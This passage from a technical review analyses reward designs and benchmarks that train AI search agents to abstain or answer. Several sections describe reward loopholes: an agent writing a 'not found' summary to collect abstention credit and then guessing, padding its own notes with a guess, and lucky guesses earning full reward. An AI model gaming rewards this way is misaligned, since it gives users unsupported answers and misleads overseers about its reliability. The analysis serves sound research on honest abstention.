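The measured benefit was small. The adjusted method beat the fixed reward on 17 of 31 test sets for abstention, its average accuracy was 72.6% compared with 72.7%, and each result comes from a single training run. Applying the adjustment at 30% strength made both abstention and accuracy clearly worse than applying it fully or not at all, which is hard to explain except as instability in training. Pan and colleagues tested 8-billion-parameter models on single-turn questions without a search tool, so their results don't show how well the method would work for a search agent.

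### Topics the model knows less well

Zhang and colleagues raise a concern about fairness. Language models tend to do worse on topics related to under-represented groups, minority cultures and less widely used languages. AWA-RL gives an agent more credit for abstaining on questions it used to get wrong, so people who ask about these topics may repeatedly get the answer "not enough information".

Any agent that abstains when unsure will do so more often on topics it knows less well. AWA-RL can also make it require more confidence before answering questions on those topics. Suppose the starting model answered questions about one country's films correctly 80% of the time and questions about another's 10% of the time. With $\gamma = 0.2$, the base credits are about 0.04 and 0.37. If the agent learns to recognise the two kinds of question and is 30% confident after its search, the reward favours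 answering the question about the first country and abstaining on the question about the second, even though the evidence it found could be equally good in both cases.

Zhang and colleagues didn't measure abstention by topic, and they recommend that developers check for such bias before deployment. They also note that they tested only one 7-billion-parameter model, mainly on multi-hop questions, and that the best courage factor depends on question difficulty and the starting model. A developer with a different model or set of questions would have to tune it again.

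## Rewards that check the evidence behind an answer

The 14-billion-parameter agent that answered "Shanghai, China" had found no page linking Ralph Pappier to *Winds of the Pampas*. If Pappier had directed the film and the reference answer had been his birthplace, the agent would still have earned the full reward. Credit for abstaining raises the reward for "not found", but a correct answer still earns 1 whether the agent read it on a page or guessed it. Under BAPO, a correct guess also cancels the credit for every abstention in its group.

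*Trust Within?* (Feng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "spurious correctness" for right answers that come from luck or invented reasoning. It is hard to say how common such answers are. When Chandradevan and colleagues deleted the evidence, Search-R1 still got 3% to 5% of questions right, by luck or from memory.

A reward can separate lucky answers from supported ones only if it depends on what the agent retrieved. It also has to allow for parametric knowledge, because an agent that remembers the answer isn't guessing, even if its search fails.

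### KbPO: what the model knows and what it found

Feng and colleagues' method, Knowledge boundary Policy Optimization (KbPO), sorts attempts by whether the model can answer the question correctly without search and whether the search returned useful text. Before training, they draw five answers to each question from the model without search, and the model passes the first test if at least three match the reference. For the second, a larger language model scores the retrieved text from 0 (irrelevant) to 1 (contains the core information), and a score of 0.5 or more counts as useful.

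Each combination has a prescribed behaviour, and the agent earns an alignment reward for following it. The values below come from the paper's appendix.

| Useful search? | Answer known? | Prescribed behaviour | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Combine the text with memory | +1.0 |
| Yes | No | Rely on the text | +1.0 |
| No | Yes | Answer from memory | +0.2 |
| No | No | Abstain | +0.5 |

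The penalty is 0.5 for ignoring useful text and 1.0 for answering when the model has neither source. The paper's main formula is simpler, with +1 for any match and −1 for any mismatch. Feng and colleagues probably changed the values for the two failed-search cases after finding that the balance between them mattered. Their 3-billion-parameter agent's error rate on TriviaQA was 94.9% before this "rebalancing" and 64.0% after it.

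The alignment reward is one of several process rewards, which score the steps of a rollout instead of its final answer. Summed over a rollout, the total is

$$R = \mathrm{F1} + \lambda\,(r_{\text{align}} + r_{\text{format}}), \qquad \lambda = 0.2$$

where $r_{\text{format}}$ collects small bonuses and penalties for things like a valid search call or a missing answer tag. Leaving those out, the formula gives these totals on a question the model doesn't know, assuming that an answer after a useful search relies on the retrieved text:

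| Final response | After a useful search | After a failed search |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Wrong answer | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| Abstention | −0.1 | 0.1 |

A lucky guess now earns 0.8, modestly less than the 1.2 for a supported answer. After a failed search, the agent should guess only if it has more than a 30% chance of being right. Suppose five rollouts all search without success, then one guesses correctly, one abstains and three give wrong answers. The advantages are about +1.91 for the lucky guess, +0.10 for the abstention and −0.67 for each wrong answer. Training still reinforces the lucky guess most, but it no longer discourages the abstention.

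### Where KbPO's conditions misfire

The judge's instructions define a score of 0.5 as text that contains "partial info but is insufficient", and KbPO's threshold counts that as a useful search. So an agent that identifies the right film but finds nothing about its director is supposed to rely on the text. Under the formula, it loses 0.1 for abstaining and gains 0.2 for a wrong answer taken from the page. Partial evidence is common in multi-hop questions, and it is the most likely to contain a tempting wrong answer. Raising the threshold might fix this, but Feng and colleagues report that doing so made the agent rely too much on memory.

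The test for known answers is unreliable on two-option questions. A model that guesses at random gets at least three out of five right half the time, so half of the two-option questions it knows nothing about would count as known. Feng and colleagues reduce the problem by preferring, among the questions counted as known, those where the model's five answers are similar.

An example from Feng and colleagues shows how hard it is to distinguish justified trust in memory from guessing. The agent was asked which of two films has the younger director. Its search returned a page about an award for medical directors, and the agent wrote that the results were irrelevant, then named the correct film. Feng and colleagues present this as justified trust in memory, but the agent stated no fact about either director, and a random guess would have been right half the time.

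The same example shows a loophole, because the judge classifies only the summary that the agent writes after searching, not the final answer. The judge counts a summary as a refusal if it states that the information is missing. An agent could therefore learn to write such a summary, receive the reward for abstaining, and then guess. Guessing would again carry no penalty. The paper doesn't report how often summaries and answers disagreed.

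The judge's scores seem fairly consistent across models. Feng and colleagues had three large models judge all 35,583 training samples, and every pairwise correlation was above 0.87. This agreement rules out the quirks of a single judge as an explanation for the scores, but not an error in the instructions that all three followed.

### What KbPO's failure rate counts

Feng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on harder versions of HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA questions. The agents could search at most twice. The main results use a "failure rate", which is meant to capture hallucination:

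$$\text{failure rate} = 100 - (\mathrm{F1} + \text{abstention rate})$$

Averaged over nine benchmarks, the failure rate for 7-billion-parameter models was 58.0% with KbPO and 69.3% with Search-R1. For 3-billion-parameter models, the rates were 64.3% and 72.2%, respectively.

One heading in the paper calls the second term the "correct refusal rate", but the published figures add up only if every abstention counts as a success. An agent that always abstained would therefore have a failure rate of 0%. Withholding a wrong answer lowers the failure rate and withholding a correct one doesn't change it, so an agent can improve its rate even if most of the answers it withholds are correct.

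For the 3-billion-parameter KbPO agent, Feng and colleagues also report F1 and abstention separately, and these average 21.6% and 14.1% over the nine benchmarks. They don't give the same breakdown for Search-R1, whose two figures must add up to 27.8%. If Search-R1 never abstained, as in other teams' tests with its ordinary prompt, its F1 was 27.8%, about 6 points higher than KbPO's. Counting only the questions each agent answered, KbPO's average F1 would still be lower, at about 25%. But if Search-R1 abstained on more than about 4% of questions, KbPO had the higher F1 on answered questions. So the failure rates alone don't show that KbPO's answers were more reliable.

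The agent's abstention rate followed difficulty only loosely. It abstained on 45% of questions from XBench, a hard benchmark on which its F1 was 0, and on about 25% of MuSiQue questions. But it abstained more often on TriviaQA (16.1%), where it performed best, than on 2WikiMultiHopQA (2.8%), where its F1 was 26.7%.

The better evidence for KbPO comes from F1 alone. When Feng and colleagues removed the alignment reward from the 3-billion-parameter version, average F1 over five question sets fell from 28.1% to 20.8%. Rewarding the agent for using the right source apparently helped it answer correctly, regardless of the effect on abstention.

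### Credit for finding the answer

Other teams reward the search directly. Wang and colleagues found that their agents trained with exact-match rewards often failed to retrieve the answer. They propose DeSA (Decoupling Search-and-Answering), which splits training into two stages. In the search stage, the reward is 1 if a reference answer appears anywhere in the retrieved text and 0 otherwise, regardless of the agent's final answer. The answering stage trains the resulting model further with the ordinary exact-match reward.

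The table follows the 3-billion-parameter agent through both stages. Faulty rollouts are those with a skipped, repeated or malformed search.

| Training | Faulty rollouts | Answer in retrieved text | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match only | 23.4% | 59.5% | 36.0% |
| DeSA, after the search stage | 14.6% | 62.6% | 29.2% |
| DeSA, after both stages | 7.0% | 64.5% | 40.3% |

Mean accuracy across the seven test sets, weighted equally, rose from 33.6% to 36.3% for this model and from 39.6% to 41.8% for the 7-billion-parameter model. Nearly half of the fall in faulty rollouts and more than a third of the improvement in retrieval came with the answering stage.

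The order of the stages matters because an agent can earn the search reward without answering properly. When Wang and colleagues let the search stage continue beyond about 50 steps, exact match collapsed while retrieval kept improving. They recommend ending the search stage just before that collapse, since agents that switched later took longer to recover.

Training with both rewards at once, each given half the weight, produced an average accuracy of 35.0%, between the results of the other two methods. Under this combined reward, a correct answer that the agent found earns 1. A lucky guess after a failed search earns 0.5, and so does finding the answer but misreading the page. A wrong guess after a failed search earns 0, as does an honest "not found".

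*SIGHT* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a smaller search reward. The agent copies what seems relevant from each result into a separate note, and it earns 0.2 if its notes contain the reference answer, even when its final answer is wrong. It earns another 0.1 for searching if its final answer has some overlap with the reference. A correct guess after a failed search therefore earns 1.1, a correct answer supported by the notes earns 1.3, and "not found" earns 0. Because the agent writes the notes itself, it could also earn the extra 0.2 for a correct guess by writing that guess in the notes.

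### Assigning credit to individual searches

An answer can appear on a page that doesn't support it. Huang and colleagues therefore built 14,000 training questions, each paired with the facts it requires and the Wikipedia passages that contain them. One question asks which dynasty the father of Burma's monarch from 1171 to 1174 belonged to. In one rollout, the agent found that Naratheinkha reigned in those years and that a king named Narathu belonged to the Pagan dynasty, but not that Narathu was Naratheinkha's father. An agent could correctly answer "Pagan" at this point without having established it.

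Huang and colleagues compared three ways to score such a search. Evidence coverage is the share of required facts the agent has retrieved, here 2 out of 3. A stricter version counts a fact only once the agent has found the facts it depends on. This gives 1 out of 3, because the fact about the dynasty depends on the one the agent missed. Answer matching, as in DeSA, only checks whether the reference answer appears.

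They also compared two ways to use the score. The simpler one adds it to the reward for the whole rollout:

$$R = \mathrm{F1} + 0.25 \times \text{score}$$

The other keeps F1 as the reward and adds credit only to the advantage of the words in a search query. The credit depends on how much new evidence the query found compared with queries at the same step in other rollouts, so a good query can get credit even in a rollout that ends with a poor answer.

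With F1 as the only reward, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 agent averaged an F1 of 51.25% over seven question sets. Adding coverage to the whole reward raised F1 to 52.64%, and assigning coverage to individual queries raised F1 to 54.34%. The gain was larger on multi-hop questions, at 4.8 points. When Huang and colleagues shuffled the credit among rollouts, so that queries received credit for evidence other queries had found, F1 fell to 52.22%, which suggests that the benefit depended mostly on matching credit to the right query. The stricter score did slightly better than plain coverage when added to the whole reward, but worse when assigned to individual queries, at 52.96%.

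Tests on 1,200 separate questions suggest that training improved the agent's search but had little visible effect on how well it used what it found. Average coverage rose from 27.5% to 32.0%, while searches per question rose only slightly, from 2.45 to 2.55. The number of questions for which the agent retrieved none of the required facts fell from 616 to 551, and the number for which it retrieved all of them rose from 142 to 167. When the two agents had the same coverage, their F1 was similar.

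### Does retrieval credit pay for "not found"?

Neither team's method rewards an honest "not found". DeSA's search stage ignores the answer, so abstaining and guessing receive the same reward there. In its answering stage, exact match still favours guessing. In Huang and colleagues' best method, the final answer's tokens get the same advantage as they would with F1 alone. If another rollout in the group answers correctly, a careful agent that finds nothing and says so may get credit for its queries while training still discourages its reply.

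Adding coverage to the whole reward can indirectly encourage abstention. Suppose every rollout in a group scores an F1 of 0, and the one that abstains has found more evidence than the rest. Its advantage is positive, so training reinforces the abstention. But a wrong answer after the same searches would get the same advantage.

Retrieval credit reduces how often an agent needs to guess, but agents still often need to. In Wang and colleagues' tests, the share of rollouts whose retrieved text lacked the answer fell from 40.5% to 35.5%. On Huang and colleagues' 1,200 questions, the better agent lacked at least one required fact 86% of the time, though it could presumably answer some of those questions anyway.

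Better searching might reduce abstention further, because more groups would contain a correct answer, and training discourages abstaining in those groups. Neither team measured abstention, and Wang and colleagues used Search-R1's prompt, which doesn't mention abstaining.

Huang and colleagues used their annotations only to reward searches. A developer could also use them to reward "not found" when a required passage is missing and to reduce the reward for an answer given without that passage.

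### RLVB: a penalty for answering too early

In a simulated puzzle, a program can go beyond checking for required passages and calculate exactly how likely each answer is, given what the agent has seen. *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (Sin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) bases its training method, Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Beliefs (RLVB), on this calculation. The agents look at images and act in games instead of searching text, but they face a similar choice between gathering more evidence and answering.

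In one game, a red cylinder is under one of four cups. The agent has lifted cups 1 and 3 without finding it, so the cylinder is under cup 2 or cup 4, with a probability of one half each.

| Next action | Outcome-only reward | RLVB reward |
|---|---|---|
| Lift cup 2 | depends on the later answer | 0.00 |
| Answer "cup 4", correctly | 1 | −7.42 |
| Answer "cup 4", wrongly | 0 | −7.42 |

The penalty is the same whether or not the guess is right, because the agent had the same evidence either way. Once the agent has lifted cup 2 and found it empty, only cup 4 is left, and the reward favours answering.

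The calculation starts from a prior $p_0(\theta)$, the probability of each possible hidden state $\theta$ before the game begins. After each observation $o_t$, the program updates it by Bayes' rule:

$$b_{t+1}(\theta) = \frac{P(o_t \mid \theta)\; b_t(\theta)}{\sum_{\theta'} P(o_t \mid \theta')\; b_t(\theta')}, \qquad b_0 = p_0$$

Here $P(o_t \mid \theta)$ is the chance of seeing $o_t$, given the agent's actions so far, if the hidden state is $\theta$. In these games an action always reveals the same thing in the same state, so the update simply removes the states that the agent has ruled out. A second program, the teacher, looks ahead from these probabilities and gives each possible action $u$ a probability $\pi^*(u \mid b_t)$, which is high for good actions. The reward is its logarithm:

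$$R = \log \pi^*(u \mid b_t)$$

A reward of −7.42 means that the teacher would give that answer about 6 times in 10,000. An unnecessary step incurs only a small time discount, so the reward penalizes answering too early much more than continuing too long.

RLVB also samples several next steps from the same point in the same game and compares them with each other. Every alternative has the same evidence behind it, so luck doesn't affect the comparison. GRPO compares whole rollouts, so one rollout's lucky guess lowers the advantage of another's honest abstention.

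### What happened to early answers

Sin and colleagues trained three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters on seven kinds of game, which they call HiddenGames. They tested the models on new games of the same kinds and on two benchmarks not used in training. In Pro-Worlds, the model sees a large picture through a small movable window. In RoboQuest, it carries out tasks in simulated kitchens.

Across the nine combinations of model and benchmark, outcome-only training lowered average accuracy by 1.0 percentage point with GRPO and 5.1 points with PPO, while RLVB raised it by 17.1 points. This is weaker evidence against outcome-only rewards than these figures suggest, partly because the runs had at most 50 updates. Even at the end, between 19% and 53% of GRPO's groups contained no success and so provided no signal. Search-R1 trained for 500 steps and did improve accuracy. The RLVB agents also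 wrote down which answers were still possible before each action, which the GRPO agents did not. Doing this raised accuracy by 3.8 points on average even without training.

The next table shows how episodes ended, averaged over the three models. An answer is early if the most likely answer had a probability below 95% when the agent gave it, or, in RoboQuest, if the agent hadn't yet seen everything the task required. (The figures pool all episodes, which puts GRPO slightly above the untrained models in total accuracy.)

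| | Untrained | GRPO, outcome only | RLVB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, with enough evidence | 13.5% | 14.0% | 36.8% |
| Right, but early | 11.0% | 11.0% | 8.1% |
| Wrong and early | 68.9% | 70.8% | 32.4% |
| Wrong, despite enough evidence | 2.6% | 3.3% | 12.8% |
| No answer | 3.9% | 0.9% | 9.7% |

About 45% of the untrained models' correct answers came before the evidence was sufficient. These are roughly the lucky guesses to which an outcome-only reward gives full credit, and GRPO left their number unchanged. With RLVB, they made up 18% of correct answers. The share of all answers, right or wrong, that were given early fell from 76–87% in the untrained models to 44–46%.

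GRPO also cut the share of unanswered episodes for one model, Qwen3.5-4B, from 9.6% to 0.7%. This resembles the loss of abstention in search agents, although an unanswered game usually means the agent ran out of steps.

Sin and colleagues also trained agents with a judge that could see the hidden answer and scored the agents' stated beliefs. In the cups game, this judge would penalise the accurate statement that two cups remain and reward a lucky claim that the cylinder is under cup 4. These agents gained 7.9 points of accuracy on average, but 56% to 83% of their answers still came early. For search agents, rewards that check for the reference answer have the same weakness.

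### More evidence, but no better use of it

RLVB's agents were more accurate because they waited. To separate waiting from better reasoning, Sin and colleagues grouped episodes by the amount of evidence $e$ the agent had when it answered, and wrote accuracy as

$$\text{accuracy} = \sum_e f(e)\, a(e)$$

where $f(e)$ is the share of episodes answered at that level and $a(e)$ is how often those answers were right. The gain over the untrained models then splits into a change in $f$ and a change in $a$. The table gives both in percentage points, with the last two totals calculated by addition. It leaves out some games and kitchen tasks where evidence couldn't be measured this way.

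| Benchmark | Total gain | From answering with more evidence | From accuracy at the same evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiddenGames | +18.1 | +26.7 | −8.5 |
| Pro-Worlds | +13.0 | +15.8 | −2.8 |
| RoboQuest | +32.1 | +31.8 | +0.3 |

With the same amount of evidence, the trained agents were no more accurate, and in HiddenGames they were less accurate. In one game about lamps, two of the trained models each gathered enough evidence to settle the answer in 295 episodes, but they answered correctly in only 48% and 33% of them. Huang and colleagues found something similar with text. Rewarding their agent for evidence led it to collect more but not to use it better.

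When the evidence was insufficient and an untrained model had just written in its notes that several answers were possible, it still answered on 3% to 68% of turns, depending on the model and benchmark. After RLVB training, this fell to between 0.1% and 2.2%. Rewarding only accurate notes didn't fix this. In a test with one 4-billion-parameter model, that reward left accuracy on HiddenGames unchanged and lowered it on the other two benchmarks.

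RLVB doesn't teach agents to abstain, though. They can take another step or give an answer, but they have no way to report that the evidence can't be found. The evidence can be found in most of these games, since the teacher solves 97.5% of HiddenGames and all of Pro-Worlds. The trained agents often kept going after further steps stopped helping. They left 19% of HiddenGames episodes unanswered, mostly in MineSweeper, compared with 7% for the untrained models. A search agent trained this way might keep searching until its budget ran out, which is better than inventing a name but still leaves the user without an explanation.

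### Why the open web has no exact probabilities

To calculate an exact probability, the program needs the starting probability of each answer and the probability of each observation if a given answer were true. A game's rules supply both. Sin and colleagues acknowledge that for tasks with unknown or open-ended rules, a developer would have to estimate these probabilities.

For *Winds of the Pampas*, the agent's search returned a page about Ralph Pappier that didn't mention the film. How much this lowers the probability that he directed it depends on how often such pages omit films their subjects directed. Suppose the probability was 10% before the agent read the page. It falls to about 5% if such pages omit half of a director's films, only to about 9% if they omit 90%, and to about 0.6% if they omit 5%. The right omission rate for this page is unknown, the initial 10% is invented, and there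 is no complete list of possible directors to divide the probability among.

A failed search is just as hard to interpret. It might mean that no page has the answer, that the query was poor, or that the search engine ranked the right page too low for the agent to see it. Pages can also be wrong, and ten pages that agree may all have copied one source, so a program can't simply multiply their probabilities as if the pages were independent.

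A developer might avoid the calculation by training an agent to wait in games and hoping the habit carries over to search. Sin and colleagues' results give this some support, since RLVB raised accuracy in the RoboQuest kitchens by 14 to 33 points although the agents had trained only on other games. They did not test the agents on text search.

The alternative is to use a fixed collection of documents and treat an answer as premature until the agent has retrieved every passage on a list like Huang and colleagues'. This would penalise the agent that answers "Pagan" without knowing who Naratheinkha's father was. It would also penalise an agent that found the same fact on a page missing from the list, or that already knew it.

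## How the choice of score changes which method looks best

An agent can raise its accuracy by always guessing, and its precision by answering a single easy question and abstaining on the rest. Liu et al. and Zhang et al. therefore judge their agents by composite scores that combine the two measures. But how confident an agent should be before it answers depends on the composite score, and neither team based its choice of score on how much a wrong answer harms the user.

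### BAPO's reliability score

Liu and colleagues define reliability as a weighted average of precision and accuracy. With $\rho$ for the abstention rate,

$$\text{reliability} = (1-\rho)\cdot\text{precision} + \rho\cdot\text{accuracy}$$

They intend the weights to penalise "lazy" abstention, since accuracy counts for more as the agent abstains more. The formula is simpler than it looks. Precision is accuracy divided by $1-\rho$, so the first term equals accuracy, and

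$$\text{reliability} = \text{accuracy} \times (1+\rho)$$

On HotpotQA, the 7-billion-parameter BAPO agent had an accuracy of 58.0% and a precision of 66.6%, which implies an abstention rate of about 12.9%. Multiplying 58.0 by 1.129 gives 65.5, the published reliability. (For averages over several question sets the identity is only approximate, because the paper averages the scores themselves.)

The short form shows when one more answer helps. Suppose the agent turns a small share $\varepsilon$ of its abstentions into answers, each with probability $p$ of being right. Accuracy rises by $p\varepsilon$ and the abstention rate falls by $\varepsilon$, so reliability rises only if

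$$p > \frac{\text{accuracy}}{1+\rho}$$

For BAPO on HotpotQA, the threshold is 0.58 / 1.129, or about 0.51. On MuSiQue, where it had an accuracy of 29.5% and abstained on 24% of questions, the threshold is about 0.24. An answer with a 40% chance of being right would therefore lower the agent's reliability on HotpotQA but raise it on MuSiQue, although a wrong answer presumably harms a user equally in both cases.

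### AWA-RL's RA-F1

Zhang and colleagues use the harmonic mean of accuracy and precision, which they call Reliability-Aware F1 (RA-F1). It also reduces to accuracy and the abstention rate:

$$\text{RA-F1} = \frac{2\cdot\text{accuracy}\cdot\text{precision}}{\text{accuracy}+\text{precision}} = \frac{2\cdot\text{accuracy}}{2-\rho}$$

The cold-started AWA-RL agent with a courage factor of $\gamma = 0.2$ had an accuracy of 0.529 and an abstention rate of 0.192, which gives the published score of 0.585. The agent trained without credit for abstaining scored 0.556. The paper reports the difference between these scores both as 2.9%, meaning percentage points, and as 5.2%, meaning the gain relative to the baseline.

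By the same reasoning as before, one more answer raises RA-F1 if

$$p > \frac{\text{accuracy}}{2-\rho} = \frac{\text{RA-F1}}{2}$$

For this agent, the confidence needed to justify a further answer is about 0.29 under RA-F1 and 0.44 under reliability, so RA-F1 penalizes guessing considerably less. If an agent currently answers every question, under reliability this threshold equals the agent's accuracy, and under RA-F1 it is half that.

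*KARL* (2026), which studies models that answer without searching, also reports a "reliability" score, calculated from the rates of correct answers, abstentions and hallucinations. Reliability scores from different papers are comparable only if they use the same formula.

### Putting a price on wrong answers

A more direct approach is to state what an error costs. Let a correct answer be worth 1 to the user, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer $-c$. The average value of an agent's responses is then

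$$\text{value} = \text{correct} - c \times \text{wrong}$$

and the break-even formula puts the threshold for answering at a confidence of $c/(1+c)$. Read backwards, reliability's threshold for BAPO implies a cost of about 1.06 on HotpotQA and 0.31 on MuSiQue, while RA-F1's threshold for AWA-RL at $\gamma = 0.2$ implies a cost of about 0.41.

The table gives several scores for the cold-started agents that Zhang and colleagues trained. The RA-F1 scores are the published ones, and the other three columns are calculated from the published accuracy and abstention rates.

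| Training | RA-F1 | Value at $c = 0.5$ | Value at $c = 1$ | Value at $c = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No credit for abstaining | 0.556 | 0.334 | 0.116 | −0.320 |
| AWA-RL, $\gamma = 0.125$ | 0.582 | 0.380 | 0.215 | −0.115 |
| AWA-RL, $\gamma = 0.2$ | 0.585 | 0.390 | 0.250 | −0.029 |
| AWA-RL, $\gamma = 0.25$ | 0.573 | 0.376 | 0.243 | −0.023 |
| AWA-RL, $\gamma = 0.5$ | 0.568 | 0.379 | 0.274 | 0.064 |
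| AWA-RL, $\gamma = 1$ | 0.561 | 0.379 | 0.299 | 0.140 |
| Fixed credit of 0.2 | 0.553 | 0.352 | 0.215 | −0.058 |
| Fixed credit of 0.4 | 0.561 | 0.373 | 0.276 | 0.083 |
| Fixed credit of 0.6 | 0.550 | 0.368 | 0.297 | 0.156 |
| Fixed credit of 0.8 | 0.540 | 0.360 | 0.293 | 0.160 |

Zhang and colleagues recommend $\gamma = 0.2$, which has the highest RA-F1. It also leads when the score deducts half as much for a wrong answer as it adds for a correct one. When the two amounts are equal, $\gamma = 1$ leads with 0.299. A fixed credit of 0.6 for abstaining, one of the baselines that AWA-RL is supposed to improve on, then scores 0.297, far above the 0.116 of the agent with no credit for abstaining. RA-F1 instead places the fixed-credit agent slightly below the no-credit agent (0.550 compared with 0.556).

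Among these agents, $\gamma = 0.2$ does best for penalties between about 0.31 and 0.59. The penalty of 0.41 implied by RA-F1 is in this range, which helps explain why selecting by RA-F1 led to this setting. Above a penalty of about 1.1, a fixed credit of 0.6 or 0.8 does best, and above about 3.2, every agent in the table does worse than one that always abstains.

These boundaries are rough. Each row seems to come from one training run, and with 3,000 test questions the standard error of a value at $c = 1$ is about 1.3 percentage points. The lead of $\gamma = 0.2$ at $c = 0.5$ is only 1 point, and the nearly tied settings at $c = 1$ could rank in either order. The 18-point gap between no credit and the best settings at $c = 1$ is much too large to be noise.

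When a wrong answer loses as much as a right answer gains, the difference in score between $\gamma = 0.2$ and $\gamma = 1$ comes almost entirely from MuSiQue. On that set, the agent with $\gamma = 0.2$ scores −0.073, because fewer than half of its answers are right, and the agent with $\gamma = 1$ scores +0.075. On the other two sets, the agents differ by less than half a point. An agent's caution therefore matters most on questions it finds hard, and an average over the three sets understates its importance to someone who asks mainly hard questions.

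BAPO's results change in the same way. The table covers four of the 3-billion-parameter agents, again with percentages calculated from the published rates.

| Training | Published reliability | Value at $c = 0.5$ | Value at $c = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, correctness reward only | 45.1 | 17.7 | −9.8 |
| BAPO | 51.3 | 25.6 | 6.4 |
| BAPO without either control | 49.0 | 24.3 | 10.8 |
| Fixed credit of 0.5 | 44.8 | 22.5 | 14.3 |

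Liu and colleagues point out that the fixed credit produced the lowest reliability of all the variants in their ablation. But when a wrong answer subtracts as much from the score as a correct answer adds, the fixed credit has the highest score in the table, more than twice BAPO's. BAPO scores higher only when the penalty for a wrong answer is below about 0.64 times the value of a correct one. So whether a fixed credit makes the agent too cautious depends on how much a wrong answer harms the user, which the experiment can't determine.

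### Choosing a reward for a given cost

In principle, a developer who knows how much a wrong answer harms the user, $c$, can put it straight into the reward, either as a penalty of $c$ for wrong answers or as a fixed credit of $c/(1+c)$ for abstaining. An agent that maximised this reward would also maximise the value to the user, but training doesn't always produce such an agent. At $c = 0.25$, the matching credit is 0.2, and the agent trained with it has a value of 0.420. This is lower than the 0.443 of the agent trained without any credit and the 0.463 of AWA-RL with $\gamma = 0.125$.

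It is safer to train agents with several settings and compare them using the relevant penalty for a wrong answer. This requires each agent's rates of correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions, which are enough to calculate its value under any penalty. A composite score alone is not enough. For example, a reliability of 60 could belong to an agent that answers every question and is right 60% of the time, or to one that answers 48% of all questions correctly and abstains on 25%.

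### How benchmarks score "not found"

Developers also compare agents on public benchmarks, most of which give no credit for abstaining. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) criticizes four widely used tests of general language models (MMLU, HellaSwag, HumanEval and GSM8K) for this. The newer benchmarks for search agents mostly give no credit for abstaining either.

*DeepSearchQA* (2026) requires complete sets of answers, such as all the cities in a state that meet some condition, and scores only the final set, using F1 calculated over items instead of words. It has 900 prompts in 17 domains, according to *FALCA* (2026), a paper on training search agents that uses it as a test. Wrong items lower the score by reducing precision. By the same algebra as for RA-F1, adding an item raises the expected score if its chance of being right is above half the current F1. But an agent that has found nothing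 has an F1 of 0, so its threshold is also 0, and any guess scores at least as well as an empty list whenever the reference set contains something.

*FALCA* also uses xbench-DeepSearch-2510, a set of 100 questions designed around the Chinese-language web. Each has a uniquely verifiable answer, which makes marking easier but means that "there is no answer" is never correct.

Some evaluations discourage abstention in their instructions. *When Search Agents Should Ask* (2026) introduces DiscoBench, which tests whether agents ask for clarification. In the version where the agent can't ask, the prompt states that results such as "not found" are "not accepted" and that the agent must keep searching until it finds the answer. An agent that abstains is disobeying the prompt, so a low abstention rate would be weak evidence of the agent's own tendencies. *Lost in the Maze* (2025), an analysis of long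 searches, uses a language model to detect "giving up", which it defines to include an explanation that the agent couldn't find enough information, a plain "I don't know" and an empty response. The study counts unsupported claims separately, but its "giving up" label doesn't distinguish an honest report of a failed search from an empty response.

*Demystifying deep search* (2025) comes closest to scoring abstention properly. Its benchmark, WebDetective, has 200 multi-hop questions and a restricted copy of Wikipedia that hides each linking entity until the agent has visited the page before it, so the researchers can record which facts the agent found. They also ask the model separately for the missing facts, in case it already knew them, and have a judge check whether the pages it visited support the answer by another route. An abstention counts as justified if the agent still lacked the evidence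 after these checks.

The benchmark summarises this as a Good Refusal F1, which combines how often the agent abstained when it lacked evidence with how often its abstentions were justified. Another F1 measures how well it used sufficient evidence. The overall generation score is the average of the two, multiplied by the share of questions on which the agent had enough evidence. Without the multiplication, an agent could earn credit for many justified abstentions by quitting after one search, when it has little evidence.

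| Model | Questions answered correctly | Good Refusal F1 | Generation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-Pro | 56.0% | 9.4% | 20.9% |
| GPT-5 | 50.5% | 8.9% | 23.2% |
| Grok-4 | 50.5% | 37.6% | 34.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 44.5% | 28.6% | 28.5% |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 18.5% | 0.0% | 4.2% |
| Doubao-1.6-Flash | 13.5% | 54.0% | 20.0% |

o3-Pro came first of 25 models by correct answers and seventh by generation score. Doubao-1.6-Flash had the best Good Refusal F1 and one of the lowest rates of correct answers. These are 2025 models, and their successors may behave differently.

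Tongyi DeepResearch's developers trained it with an outcome-only reward of 0 or 1 for correctness. It lacked sufficient evidence on 93 of the 200 questions (46.5%), and its Good Refusal F1 of zero means it made no justified abstentions on them. Qwen3-30B-Think, a general model of similar size from the same company, scored 12.5% on that measure. We would expect this difference if the reward encouraged guessing, but without a test of the model before reinforcement learning, we can't tell whether the reward caused it.

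HopRefusalBench has only unanswerable questions, so it tests whether models refuse when they should but can't detect over-abstention. Xie and colleagues count a refusal as correct only if it gives the right reason, and the best of the ten models they tested scored 42.9%. This rule explains little of the low score, since each model gave the right reason in 84.7% to 98.4% of its refusals. However, the rule does score a wrong answer the same as a vague refusal.

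None of these search benchmarks simply subtracts a point for a wrong answer. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) does, but it tests what models know, not how they search. Its index is

$$100 \times \frac{\text{correct} - \text{incorrect}}{\text{all questions}}$$

with nothing for abstentions or partly correct answers. That is the value at $c = 1$. A model that gets half the questions right and half wrong scores 0, the same as a model that always abstains. Chandradevan and colleagues also cite a penalty-aware evaluation by Do Rosario, Younes and Pires (2026), which removes answers from the documents given to a model, but that test covers a single round of retrieval, not an agent that can search again.

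### What answerable questions leave out

All the test questions in BAPO and AWA-RL have answers, so abstaining can at best avoid an error, and it always counts against accuracy. The results show how many correct answers an agent gives up for each wrong answer it withholds, but not what it does when no search would help.

Chandradevan and colleagues ran the same questions with and without their evidence. With the evidence in place, Search-R1 answered 38.5% of the NQ questions and 40.3% of the HotpotQA questions correctly. Qwen3-32B answered 35.8% and 32.0% correctly, so Search-R1 would rank first on a test with only answerable questions. They then deleted the evidence and had the search tool report that it had found nothing reliable.

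| With the evidence deleted | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1, NQ | 5.8% | 92.6% | 0.8% |
| Qwen3-32B, NQ | 0.0% | 0.4% | 99.6% |
| Search-R1, HotpotQA | 4.3% | 95.0% | 0.7% |
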